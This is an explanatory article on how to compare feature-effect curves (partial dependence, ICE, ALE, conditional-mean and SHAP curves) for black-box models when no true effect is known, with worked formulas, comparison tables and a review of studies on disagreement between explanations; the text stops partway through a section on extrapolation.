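# How to judge feature-effect explanations of a black-box model when the true effect is unknown

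## What feature-effect curves are and what it means to have no correct answer

A feature-effect curve is a graph of how a model's predictions change with the value of one input. Analysts draw these curves for black-box models, such as large collections of decision trees or neural networks, which they can query for predictions but whose workings they cannot read. The curves are common in applied science. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) lists uses in medicine, engineering, microbiology and climate research, including curves for the effect of age and cholesterol on the predicted probability of heart disease.

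Suppose a table of bicycle hires has one row for every hour, recording the number of bikes hired and some features (the hour of the day, the temperature, the month, and whether it was a working day). A model trained on the table takes the features and predicts the number of hires. *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024), which presents a Python package for drawing effect curves, uses a public dataset of this kind. Its curve for the hour of the day has two sharp peaks, at about 7:30 and 17:00, when people ride to and from work.

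That curve averages over the other features in the table, and the methods for drawing one differ in what they average and over which rows. How much the choice of method matters depends on feature dependence and interactions. Feature dependence is a statistical relation between inputs. For example, temperature and month are related because warm hours fall mostly in summer. An interaction occurs when the effect of one feature in the model changes with the value of another. In the bike data, predicted hires peak at commuting times on weekdays and between about 13:00 and 16:00 at weekends, so the effect of the hour depends on the day. Dependence in the data and interactions in the model can each occur without the other. A model with no interactions involving temperature is additive in temperature, meaning it equals a function of temperature plus a function of all the other features.

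In the formulas below, f is the model, X is the feature under study, and Z is all the other features together. The table has n rows, and row i has the values xᵢ and zᵢ. E is an average over the population that the rows come from. Each method has a target quantity, or estimand, which is the exact population curve it is meant to estimate, and a procedure for approximating that curve from the rows.

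### Partial dependence and ICE curves

Partial dependence (PD), which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, is the average prediction when one feature takes a set value for everybody and the other features vary as they do in the population:

PD(x) = E[ f(x, Z) ]

To estimate the curve's value at 25 degrees, the analyst sets the temperature to 25 in every row, leaves the other columns unchanged, runs the model f on all n altered rows and averages the outputs. The average is (1/n) Σᵢ f(25, zᵢ), where zᵢ is the other columns' values in row i. Repeating this over a grid of temperatures gives the curve.

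The same calculation without the averaging gives one curve per row, ICEᵢ(x) = f(x, zᵢ). *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves and pointed out that PD is their average. An ICE curve is the model's response for one row, evaluated point by point, so it involves no population and no estimation. If the model is additive in temperature, all the ICE curves have the same shape and differ only in height. Curves that cross or diverge are a sign of interaction.

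Both methods query the model at every pairing of a grid value with a row, and some of those pairings never happen. For example, a row recorded at 8:00 on a January morning is given a temperature of 30 degrees while its month and hour stay the same. Querying a model at combinations that the data rarely or never contain is called extrapolation. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) illustrates it with 200 points scattered tightly around the line x₂ = x₁. PD at x₁ = 0.3 averages the model's predictions along the entire vertical line through 0.3, and most of that line has no data nearby. A simple parametric model of the correct form might still predict well there, but a regression tree cannot be expected to, because no training data constrained its output in that region.

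### The conditional-mean curve

One way to avoid the empty space is to average only over rows that really have the feature value in question. This gives the conditional-mean curve:

M(x) = E[ f(X, Z) | X = x ]

To get the curve's value at 25 degrees, the analyst takes the rows whose temperature is close to 25, sets their temperature to exactly 25, runs the model on them and averages the predictions. Every input to the model is therefore close to a real row. The analyst has to choose how close to 25 a row must be, since few rows will have a temperature of exactly 25.

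The curve is realistic, but it mixes in the effects of correlated features. Hours near 25 degrees are mostly summer hours, so the average at that point reflects what the model has learned about both summer and warmth. Apley compares this with omitted-variable bias in regression, where a variable takes on the effect of a correlated one that the analyst left out. If the model is f = x₁ + x₂² and the two features are dependent, the conditional-mean curve for x₁ is x₁ plus the average of x₂² among rows with that value of x₁, even though the model is linear in x₁.

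The names for this curve in the literature are confusing. Apley calls it the M plot, short for "marginal plot", and warns that some software uses "marginal plot" for partial dependence. Baniecki and colleagues call it conditional dependence.

### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE) keep the restriction to nearby rows but average changes in the prediction where the conditional-mean curve averages the predictions themselves. For a smooth model the target is

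ALE(x) = ∫ E[ ∂f(t, Z)/∂t | X = t ] dt − c, with t running from x₀ to x

Here x₀ is a value near the bottom of the feature's range, and c is a constant that sets the height of the curve. The formula averages the model's slope with respect to temperature over only the rows that have temperature t, then adds up those averages from the coldest value to x.

Decision trees have no useful slope, because their predictions move in jumps, so in practice the calculation uses differences:

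1. Cut the temperature range into K intervals with edges b₀ < b₁ < … < b_K, usually at quantiles so that each holds about the same number of rows.
2. For every row in interval k, run the model twice, once with the temperature at the upper edge and once at the lower edge, and take the difference f(bₖ, zᵢ) − f(bₖ₋₁, zᵢ).
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the leftmost interval to the one that contains x, then subtract the constant c.

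The pairing in step 2 removes what the correlated features contribute on their own. Both predictions in a pair come from the same row, with the same month and hour, so those contributions cancel in the difference. With f = x₁ + x₂², the difference for x₁ is exactly the width of the interval, and summing the differences recovers the straight line.

The method moves each row no further than the edges of its own interval, so the queries stay near the data as long as the intervals are narrow. It also needs only 2n model evaluations however many intervals there are, whereas PD needs n for every grid point. Apley calculates that with 50 grid points, PD needs 25 times as many evaluations.

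Adding the constant c is an example of centring, which means shifting a curve up or down without changing its shape. ALE curves are normally centred to have a mean of zero over the data, though Baniecki and colleagues note that in practice people add the model's mean prediction back. The height of a raw PD curve is an average prediction. Goldstein and colleagues make all their ICE curves meet at one feature value, usually the lowest or highest, to make differences in shape visible. In the bike-sharing comparison from LMU Munich's lecture slides, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the PD and ALE curves look alike but sit on different vertical scales. A gap in height between two such curves is meaningful only if both are centred the same way.

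### Shapley values and the SHAP curve

The SHAP curve comes from a method for explaining single predictions. Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in 1953 to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied them to models under the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. In SHAP, the players are the features of one row, and the payoff is the difference between that row's prediction and the average prediction.

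The division needs a value v(S) for every set S of features, namely the output to expect from the model when only the features in S are known. With p features in all, the share of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S that do not contain j

When the features' values are revealed one at a time, the expected output changes as feature j's value appears. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders of the features, and the weights come from this averaging. For any row, the Shapley values of all the features add up to its prediction minus the average prediction.

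The formula does not specify what "only the features in S are known" means. A model normally needs every input to return an output, so the unknown features still need values. Marginal masking takes these values from other rows and ignores how they depend on the known features. Conditional masking uses only values that are plausible given the known features, so v(S) becomes the average prediction among rows that share the values in S. Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree only when the features are independent.

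*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with two features that are always equal and take the values 0 and 1 equally often. The model returns x₁ and ignores x₂. For the row (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is ½, so the two features share a credit of ½. Under marginal masking, revealing x₂ never changes the expected output, so x₁ receives the whole ½ and x₂ receives 0. Under conditional masking, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so revealing x₂ first raises the expected output from ½ to 1, while revealing it second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives x₂ a credit of ¼, half the total, even though the model never uses it.

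Janzing and colleagues conclude that marginal masking is the right choice. They treat the inputs of a program as causes of its output, however the corresponding things are related outside the computer. Marginal masking computes the result of setting one input by hand, which leaves the distribution of the others unchanged. The argument is persuasive if the goal is to learn which inputs the function uses. It doesn't solve the problem of extrapolation, because marginal masking builds hybrid rows from feature values that may not belong together. Conditional masking avoids these hybrids, but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) explains that it requires estimates of conditional distributions for arbitrary sets of features. Software such as the shapr package offers several ways to make those estimates. In the original SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee defined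 their values with conditional expectations but then assumed independent features to make the computation manageable, which turns the calculation into the marginal one.

A SHAP curve collects these single-row values into a feature effect. Writing φ(X, Z) for the Shapley value of the feature under study, the target is

SHAP(x) = E[ φ(X, Z) | X = x ]

The analyst computes the feature's Shapley value in many rows, plots each one against the feature's value in that row (the SHAP dependence plot), and draws a smooth curve through the points. Gkolemis and colleagues use a spline, a smooth curve built from polynomial pieces. The number of sets S doubles with every added feature, so software computes exact Shapley values only for tables with few features and otherwise samples sets at random. Under marginal masking, the model receives hybrid rows that take the known features from one row and the rest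 from another, so it can be made to extrapolate, as in PD. The final average, however, uses only rows that actually have the value x.

A model's prediction can fall as a feature increases even where the feature's SHAP curve rises, although people often read a rising curve to mean that the prediction goes up too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a heart-disease model. Around one patient, the SHAP values for age increase with age, yet raising that patient's age with everything else fixed lowers the predicted risk. The plot contains only age's share of the prediction, and a change in age can also change the shares of other features, such as chest pain during exercise. This problem does not arise in an additive model, where every Shapley value for age equals the model's age component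 minus its average.

### Three things that "no ground truth" can mean

In machine learning, ground truth is the known correct answer used to evaluate an estimate. Feature-effect curves on real data have no ground truth. This can refer to three separate problems, and solving one does little to solve the others.

Several target quantities are defensible. Even if an analyst knew the model's formula and the exact distribution of the features, and so had nothing to estimate, PD, ALE, the conditional-mean curve and the SHAP curve would be different functions. Apley gives the example of the model f = x₁x₂, with two standard normal features whose correlation is ρ. The PD curve for x₁ is zero everywhere, and the ALE curve is the parabola ρ(x₁² − 1). Both are exact. The flat line is reasonable because the effect of x₁ is positive for half of all rows and negative for the other half, so it cancels on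 average. The parabola is also reasonable when ρ is large and positive, because rows with a high x₁ then tend to have a high x₂, and for those rows the prediction does rise with x₁. Apley, who invented one of the two methods, does not choose between them and adds that with an interaction this strong, nobody should read the single-feature curves alone. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that asking which of two explanations of a single prediction is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which assumptions one prefers. A clearer question can sometimes settle this kind of disagreement, but more data cannot.

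*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the fitted model from the true function, which gives the expected outcome for each combination of features. Either can go into the PD formula. For bike hire, the true function would give the average number of hires at a given hour, temperature, month and so on. This function is unknown for real data, so its PD curve can't be computed, even if everyone agrees to use PD.

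How much this matters depends on what the curve is for. Somebody who audits the hire company's model wants to know what the model does, including its mistakes, and doesn't need the true function. Somebody who wants to learn how riders respond to weather also needs the model to be right. In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) take the auditor's position for their own method. In their view, the most one can ask of it is an accurate description of the given model, and the method is not to blame if that model is bad. They also give an example, from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a good fit would not be enough. A regression of scurvy on citrus consumption suggests that citrus prevents the disease, but boiled citrus juice did not protect sailors, because boiling degrades the vitamin C that prevents scurvy. Even a perfect curve for citrus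 would therefore have misled anyone who used it to plan a ship's supplies.

The formulas average over a population, but the analyst has only n rows, so the curve is an estimate. Goldstein and colleagues described the estimated PD curve as a twofold approximation, in which a fitted model replaces the true function and a sample replaces the population. This paragraph concerns only the second replacement, which is the easiest of the difficulties to deal with. If the rows played no part in training the model, the PD estimate is correct on average for that model, as Heiß and colleagues explain, and it varies less as rows are added. The ALE estimate also approaches its target if the intervals become narrower while the number of rows grows fast enough to keep them filled.

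Once an analyst has chosen a model and a population, the model's PD at 25 degrees is one definite number. If the population is the table itself, say all the hours of last year, that number is a finite average that a computer can calculate exactly. An analyst who is unsure whether to believe it is usually unsure whether PD is the right target or whether the model resembles the city.

The population must be fixed as carefully as the model, because changing either can change the PD curve. Baniecki and colleagues take a model that returns 1 when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and 0 otherwise. Its PD at x₁ = 1 equals the share of the population with a positive x₂. This is 0.5 if x₂ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and 0.75 if it is spread evenly between −1 and 3. Both values are correct for the same model. A published PD curve is therefore incompletely specified unless it comes with a description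 of the rows used to compute it.

The other curves are harder to define as exactly. On a finite table, the conditional-mean curve depends on the width of the neighbourhood, ALE on the placement of the intervals, and the SHAP curve on the smoothing and often on random sampling. Conditional masking adds a statistical model of the features, which can also be wrong. Two analysts with the same model, rows and target can therefore get slightly different curves. They can check how much their choices matter by varying them and redrawing the curve.

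## Why valid methods draw different curves for the same model

Choices such as interval width usually shift a curve only a little, but the choice of target quantity can change it much more, as an exact calculation for a two-feature model shows.

### Five exact curves for one model

Let the model be

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂

Both features follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and their correlation is 0.9. The product term is an interaction because it makes the slope of the prediction in x₁ depend on x₂. That slope is 1 + x₂. Extrapolation causes no error here, because the formula defines the model everywhere, even where there are no data.

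Because X₁ and X₂ are correlated normal variables, the average of X₂ among rows with a given x₁ is 0.9x₁, and the average of X₂² is 0.81x₁² + 0.19. The average prediction over the population is 0 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. Each curve below is shifted to have a mean of zero over the population, so that the curves can be compared. Since the average of X₁² is 1, any x₁² term then appears as x₁² − 1.

**Partial dependence** (PD) fixes x₁ and averages the model's output over all values of X₂, whatever x₁ is. The term x₂²/2 averages to 0.5 and the product term averages to 0, which gives x₁ + 0.5. After centring, the curve is x₁.

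**Accumulated local effects.** ALE averages the slope 1 + x₂ among rows with X₁ = t, which gives 1 + 0.9t. Integrating over t gives x₁ + 0.45x₁² plus a constant, so the centred curve is x₁ + 0.45(x₁² − 1). Apley gives the ALE curve of f = x₁x₂ as ρ(x₁² − 1), but applying the paper's own definition in the same way gives half that, (ρ/2)(x₁² − 1).

The **conditional-mean curve** averages the prediction itself over rows with the given x₁, which gives x₁ + (0.81x₁² + 0.19)/2 + 0.9x₁². The centred curve is x₁ + 1.305(x₁² − 1).

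**SHAP with marginal masking.** With two features there are only two orders in which to reveal them, so the Shapley value of x₁ is

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})]

Under marginal masking, v(∅) = 1.4, v({1}) = x₁ + 0.5, v({2}) = x₂²/2, and v({1,2}) is the prediction. Adding feature 1 changes v by x₁ − 0.9 when feature 2 is masked and by x₁ + x₁x₂ when it is not. The average of these two changes is φ₁ = x₁ + x₁x₂/2 − 0.45. The SHAP curve averages φ₁ over rows with the given x₁, where X₂ averages 0.9x₁, which gives x₁ + 0.45(x₁² − 1), the same curve as ALE.

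**SHAP with conditional masking.** Now v({1}) is the uncentred conditional-mean curve, and v({2}) = 0.9x₂ + 1.4x₂². Revealing x₁ first changes the expected output by x₁ + 1.305(x₁² − 1). Revealing it second changes the expected output by x₁ + x₁x₂ − 0.9x₂ − 0.9x₂², which averages 0.19x₁ + 0.171(x₁² − 1) over rows with the same x₁. The mean of these two curves in x₁ is 0.595x₁ + 0.738(x₁² − 1).

| Curve for x₁ | Formula | x₁ = −2 | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 2 |
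|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD | x₁ | −2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| ALE | x₁ + 0.45(x₁² − 1) | −0.65 | −0.45 | 3.35 |
| Conditional mean | x₁ + 1.305(x₁² − 1) | 1.92 | −1.31 | 5.92 |
| SHAP, marginal masking | x₁ + 0.45(x₁² − 1) | −0.65 | −0.45 | 3.35 |
| SHAP, conditional masking | 0.595x₁ + 0.738(x₁² − 1) | 1.02 | −0.74 | 3.40 |

At x₁ = 2 the highest value is almost three times the lowest. At x₁ = −2 even the sign differs, with PD, ALE and marginal SHAP putting the feature's effect below average and the conditional-mean curve and conditional SHAP putting it above. A larger sample would not remove these differences, because none of the numbers contains an error.

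The curves also slope in opposite directions at x₁ = −2, where PD has a slope of 1 and ALE has a slope of −0.8. A row with x₁ = −2 typically has x₂ near −1.8, so the model's slope in x₁ for such a row is about 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. PD averages the slope over all values of x₂, including positive ones that almost never occur with x₁ = −2. Raising x₁ from −2 therefore raises the average prediction over all rows but lowers it over rows with x₁ near −2.

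### Separating dependence from interaction

The example contains both feature dependence and an interaction. Removing one at a time shows what each contributes.

| Curve for x₁ | Correlation 0.9, with product | Correlation 0, with product | Correlation 0.9, no product |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| ALE | x₁ + 0.45(x₁² − 1) | x₁ | x₁ |
| Conditional mean | x₁ + 1.305(x₁² − 1) | x₁ | x₁ + 0.405(x₁² − 1) |
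| SHAP, marginal masking | x₁ + 0.45(x₁² − 1) | x₁ | x₁ |
| SHAP, conditional masking | 0.595x₁ + 0.738(x₁² − 1) | x₁ | 0.595x₁ + 0.2025(x₁² − 1) |

With a correlation of zero, all five curves are the same line, although the model still has its interaction. The curves also match for any other smooth model with independent features, because knowing x₁ then gives no information about the other features. Averaging over the rows near a given value of x₁ is therefore the same as averaging over all rows, and averaging slopes and adding them up gives the same curve as averaging predictions directly.

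The interaction is still in the model, but it shows only in single rows. Each ICE curve has a slope of 1 + x₂. The Shapley value of x₁ is x₁ + x₁x₂/2, which is 4 for the row (2, 2) and 0 for the row (2, −2). Averaging over X₂ cancels these differences, so agreement between the average curves is not evidence that a model lacks interactions.

If we drop the product but keep the correlation, the model becomes f = x₁ + x₂²/2, which is additive. PD, ALE and marginal SHAP all give x₁. The conditional-mean curve also includes a parabola from x₂²/2. Conditional SHAP includes half of that parabola, and its slope drops from 1 to 0.595 because it now assigns x₂ some credit for helping to predict x₁.

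This also splits the 1.305 in the full example into 0.405 from the separate effect of x₂ and 0.9 from the product. The 0.45 in the ALE curve requires both dependence and interaction. PD, ALE and marginal SHAP can differ from one another only when both are present, but dependence alone is enough to change the conditional-mean curve and conditional SHAP.

ALE and marginal SHAP match for this model by coincidence. SHAP halves the product because it splits it equally between two features, while ALE produces a half by integrating a slope proportional to t. With f = x₁²x₂ and the same correlation, the ALE curve is 0.6x₁³ and the marginal SHAP curve is 0.45(x₁³ − x₁). At x₁ = 2, ALE is 4.8, marginal SHAP is 2.7, PD is 0, and the conditional mean is 7.2.

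Curves can also differ in where an effect stops. Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou (2022), in *DALE*, used a model that returns 1 − x₁ − x₂ when the two features sum to at most 1, and returns 0 otherwise. The first feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the second always equals it. Their exact results are:

- PD is (1 − x₁)²/2, which declines along the whole range.
- The conditional mean is 1 − 2x₁ up to x₁ = 0.5, then 0.
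- ALE falls with a slope of −1 up to 0.5, then stays flat.

Gkolemis and colleagues call the ALE curve correct and the other two misleading, because the conditional mean combines both features' effects and PD uses unrealistic rows. The PD curve still declines at x₁ = 0.75 because the model does respond to x₁ at points such as (0.75, 0.1), even though they never occur. Calling the PD curve wrong assumes that the model's behaviour outside the data should not count. That assumption is reasonable for many purposes, but it cannot be proved mathematically.

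### The functional ANOVA decomposition

Statisticians have a general way to separate the effect of one feature from the effects of combinations. The functional ANOVA decomposition (ANOVA stands for analysis of variance) writes a model as a constant, plus a function of each feature, plus a function of each pair, and so on:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

The construction starts with the constant f₀, which is the average prediction. The main effect fᵢ is the average prediction once xᵢ is known, minus f₀. The part for a pair of features is the average prediction once both are known, minus their main effects and f₀. Each part therefore contains only what the parts with fewer features leave over, and the parts always add up to the model.

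When the features are independent, the variances of the parts add up to the variance of the model's predictions. In the example with zero correlation, the parts are 0.5, x₁, (x₂² − 1)/2 and x₁x₂. The last three average zero and are uncorrelated with one another, so the total variance is 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. The main effect of x₁ accounts for 40% of this variance, the main effect of x₂ for 20% and the interaction for 40%. Each feature's main effect is also its centred PD curve in this case.

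Dependence between features makes "the average prediction once x₁ is known" ambiguous, just as it does for Shapley values. At a correlation of 0.9, marginal masking gives main effects of x₁ − 0.9 and x₂²/2 − 1.4, with an interaction part of x₁x₂ + 0.9. Conditional masking gives main effects of x₁ + 1.305(x₁² − 1) and 0.9x₂ + 1.4(x₂² − 1). Its interaction part, which has to undo the double counting in those main effects, is x₁x₂ − 0.9x₂ − 1.305x₁² − 0.9x₂² + 1.305. Either set adds up exactly to f once the constant 1.4 is included, so exact addition doesn't show that a decomposition is the right one.

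The conditional version can produce an interaction part for a model that has no interaction. If f = x₁ + x₂ and the correlation is 0.9, each main effect is 1.9 times its feature, and the interaction part is −0.9(x₁ + x₂), which cancels the excess. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) derives the general formulas for two correlated normal features and attributes this correction to their correlation.

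Hooker proposed another solution in 2007. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) describes the solution's central requirement, hierarchical orthogonality, which means that the part for a set of features must be uncorrelated with the parts for its subsets. The interaction part must contain nothing that x₁ or x₂ could explain alone, but the two main effects may be correlated with each other.

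For the worked example, the requirement means that the interaction part must average zero at every value of x₁ and at every value of x₂. The main effect is then x₁ + 0.497(x₁² − 1), where 0.497 is 0.9/(1 + 0.81). This is another exact curve for the same model, close to ALE but not equal to it, with values of 3.49 at x₁ = 2 and −0.51 at x₁ = −2. A SHAP curve built from Hooker's parts would be the same, because each feature's half-share of the interaction averages to zero.

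Hooker's version is harder to compute. Apley points out that it requires estimating the joint distribution of all the features, which is difficult when there are many, and solving for all the parts at once. ALE avoids both difficulties. Recent work has made Hooker's version easier to compute in particular settings. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) constructs explicit building blocks for continuous features in a bounded box, provided that the joint density stays bounded and never gets close to zero inside the box. Strongly correlated features fit this condition poorly because their data leave much of the box empty.

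### Masking and the share of interactions

Fumagalli and colleagues use functional ANOVA to sort several dozen explanation methods. In their scheme, an analyst first decides what to explain (one prediction or the whole model, one feature or a group) and then makes two more choices.

One choice is the masking. Besides marginal and conditional masking, they include baseline masking, which sets the omitted features to fixed reference values such as their means. The other choice is how much of the interactions a feature receives:

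- A pure effect is the change in expected output when the feature is the only one revealed. It includes the main effect and no interactions.
- A full effect is the change when the feature is revealed last, after all the others. It includes every interaction that involves the feature.
- A partial effect is the Shapley value, which divides each interaction equally among the features in it.

They illustrate the shares with three independent standard normal features and the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. For x₁, the pure effect is x₁, the partial effect is x₁ + x₁x₂/2 + x₁x₂x₃/3, and the full effect is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. At the point (1, 1, 1), these effects equal 1, 1.83 and 3.

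Applying both choices to the correlated example gives nine answers for one row, x₁ = x₂ = 2, where the prediction is 8. The baseline is zero for both features.

| Masking | Pure effect of x₁ | Partial effect (Shapley) | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Marginal | 1.10 | 3.55 | 6.00 |
| Conditional | 5.92 | 3.26 | 0.60 |

Under marginal masking the effect grows as x₁ receives more of the interaction. Under conditional masking it shrinks, because x₂ = 2 already implies that x₁ is probably near 1.8, and little is left for x₁ to add when it comes last. The two choices therefore can't be considered separately: moving from a pure to a full effect has opposite consequences in the second and third rows. (The marginal pure effect is 1.10, where the centred PD curve has 2.00, because it subtracts the average prediction of 1.4 and PD's own average is only 0.5. The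 gap of 0.9 is the same at every x₁.)

Fumagalli and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where the true function used only three of four normally distributed features. They fitted a linear model with the right terms, which reproduced the function almost perfectly, and they computed the conditional distributions from the known formula instead of estimating them. At a correlation of 0.9, all four features, including the unused one, had about equally high conditional pure effects at the point (1, 1, 1, 1), and their full effects were small. In the version without interactions, 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃, the conditional pure effect works out to 5.6 for each used feature and 5.4 for the unused one.

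On real data, how much of the interactions an effect includes can matter as much. In a boosted-tree model of Californian house prices, each feature's effect was its contribution to the variance of the predictions under marginal masking. Median income had almost no pure effect but a strong full effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude. In a language model that scores the sentiment of film reviews, the word "but" in "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" had a negative pure effect and positive partial and full effects. "But" reverses the sense of "bad", which requires both words to be present.

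In this scheme, PD is a pure effect with marginal masking, the conditional-mean curve is a pure effect with conditional masking, and the two kinds of SHAP are partial effects. A centred ICE curve corresponds to a full effect with baseline masking. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) formalised the scheme in *GRANITE* and used it to search for regions of the data where explanations agree. Under their definition, two explanations of the same kind can disagree only because they differ in masking or in how they treat interactions.

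ALE fits less well. Fumagalli and colleagues list it beside the conditional-mean curve as a pure effect with conditional masking, but note that the masking applies to the model's slope and that the result is hard to relate exactly to the prediction. This makes a large difference in the worked example, where the two curves are at 3.35 and 5.92 when x₁ = 2. The list of choices for effect curves should therefore also include whether to average predictions or changes in predictions.

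The masking label also omits the final averaging step of a SHAP curve. This step averages over rows that actually have the given x₁, so the curve reflects dependence between features even when the masking ignores it. This is why the marginal SHAP curve in the example contains the correlation and PD does not. "SHAP with marginal masking" therefore fully describes the single-row values but not how they were averaged into a curve.

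### What practitioners do when explanations disagree

The best-known evidence on how people handle such conflicts concerns explanations of single predictions, not effect curves. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used methods such as SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They judged disagreement by comparing the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the numbers themselves were not comparable between methods, which is sensible because the methods define them differently.

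Krishna and colleagues then showed another 25 people, from universities and industry, pairs of explanations for a neural network that predicted whether a criminal defendant would be scored as high-risk. Participants who saw a disagreement could choose one explanation or neither. They often gave reasons unrelated to the specific case, such as a method's theory or how recently it was published, or preferred the explanation that matched their intuition.

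Fourteen participants had met disagreements in their own work. Half of them resolved these with personal rules of thumb, 36% described no way of resolving them, and 14% proposed a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary heuristics or did not know what to do, represents only 12 people, so it is weak evidence of how common the habit is. It does show that experienced users can lack a procedure. Choosing the explanation that looks right is a poor substitute because it favours what the analyst already believed about the model.

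Another response is to reduce the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something the developer can control while training the model. This may help someone who can still choose the model, but it does not help with a model already in use. Agreement reached this way also does not show which explanation of the original model answered the analyst's question.

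## Choosing the curve that answers the question

Even a perfectly estimated feature-effect curve can mislead people if its target quantity answers a different question from the one they asked. More data will not reveal this mistake, so the first test of a curve is whether its target fits the question.

People may ask three different questions about temperature in the bike-hire model. The company may ask how its forecasts would change if a faulty thermometer read five degrees too high. This question is about how the model responds when only the temperature input changes, since the fault leaves the hour and month alone. A manager planning staff levels may ask how many hires the model predicts for hours at 25 degrees. Those are mostly summer hours, and the staffing plan should reflect that. A city planner may ask how many more people would ride if a particular day turned out warmer. That question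 is about riders, and the model is only a source of evidence.

| Question | Curve that fits | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model do when one input changes? | ICE for one row, PD for the average over all rows, ALE for small changes near the data | Whether predictions at unusual combinations should count |
| What does the model predict for cases that occur? | Conditional-mean curve | The width of the neighbourhood |
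| What would happen in the world after an intervention? | PD, the conditional-mean curve or a causal dependence plot | A model close to the true function, and knowledge of how the features cause one another |

The table leaves out SHAP curves because they divide credit among the features, which may not answer any of the three questions when the model has interactions.

Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that software makes users translate their question into a choice of technique, and that most users can't be assumed to have this skill. They propose that a language model do the translation. Their argument is conceptual and they did not test it in a user study, but it is consistent with the interviews in which experienced data scientists had no procedure for resolving disagreements.

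### True to the model or true to the data

For Shapley values, the difference between explaining a model and describing its data became a dispute about how to mask features. Janzing and colleagues hold that marginal masking is right in general. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application. They call marginal masking "true to the model" because it credits only features that the model uses, and conditional masking "true to the data" because it preserves the correlations between features.

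They illustrated the difference with a linear model that predicted death within five years for 25,535 people in an American health survey. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Conditional masking still assigned credit to body mass index, because it is correlated with the features in the model. Chen and colleagues say this could help detect bias, since a model can depend on a sensitive attribute through its correlates. They add that simpler methods could also find such correlates.

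Their argument for marginal masking used a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their average values in that order, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The marginal ranking produced a much larger fall. This follows almost directly from the definitions. In a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of feature j is βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), where βⱼ is its coefficient and μⱼ its mean, which is also how much the output falls when the feature moves to its mean. The experiments by Janzing and colleagues have the same weakness, since they took βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ) as the correct attribution for their linear models and found that marginal masking came closer to it. These experiments show what marginal masking measures without giving an independent reason to want that quantity.

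Chen and colleagues' test of the argument for conditional masking is better because its correct answer did not come from either definition. They took real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of those 40 and adding noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. The Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and conditional masking returns some credit to the dropped genes.

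The same paper weakens this argument by showing another way to get the improvement. Chen and colleagues kept marginal masking but replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. This also recovered more of the true genes, and the fit took seconds, whereas computing conditional masking took six hours. Both approaches have the drawback of giving some credit to a gene that is merely correlated with an active one.

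The two sides agree on a good deal, although *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the matter controversial. Chen and colleagues accept that being true to the model is best for most applications of explainable AI, where the goal is to explain the model itself. The two sides still disagree about whether an explanation of a model should also serve as evidence about the data.

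### The extrapolation objection

PD is true to the model in this sense, but this requires querying the model where there are no data. Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that methods that do this can be highly misleading. In a model that includes both sex and pregnancy, for example, these methods require predictions for pregnant men.

Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome equal to x₁ plus a little noise, so x₂ had no effect. Both features ranged from 0 to 1, with a correlation parameter of 0.9. They trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees whose predictions are averaged) on 200 points and repeated this 100 times. Near the data, the forests' predictions depended little on x₂, but in the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, they changed with x₂ as well as x₁.

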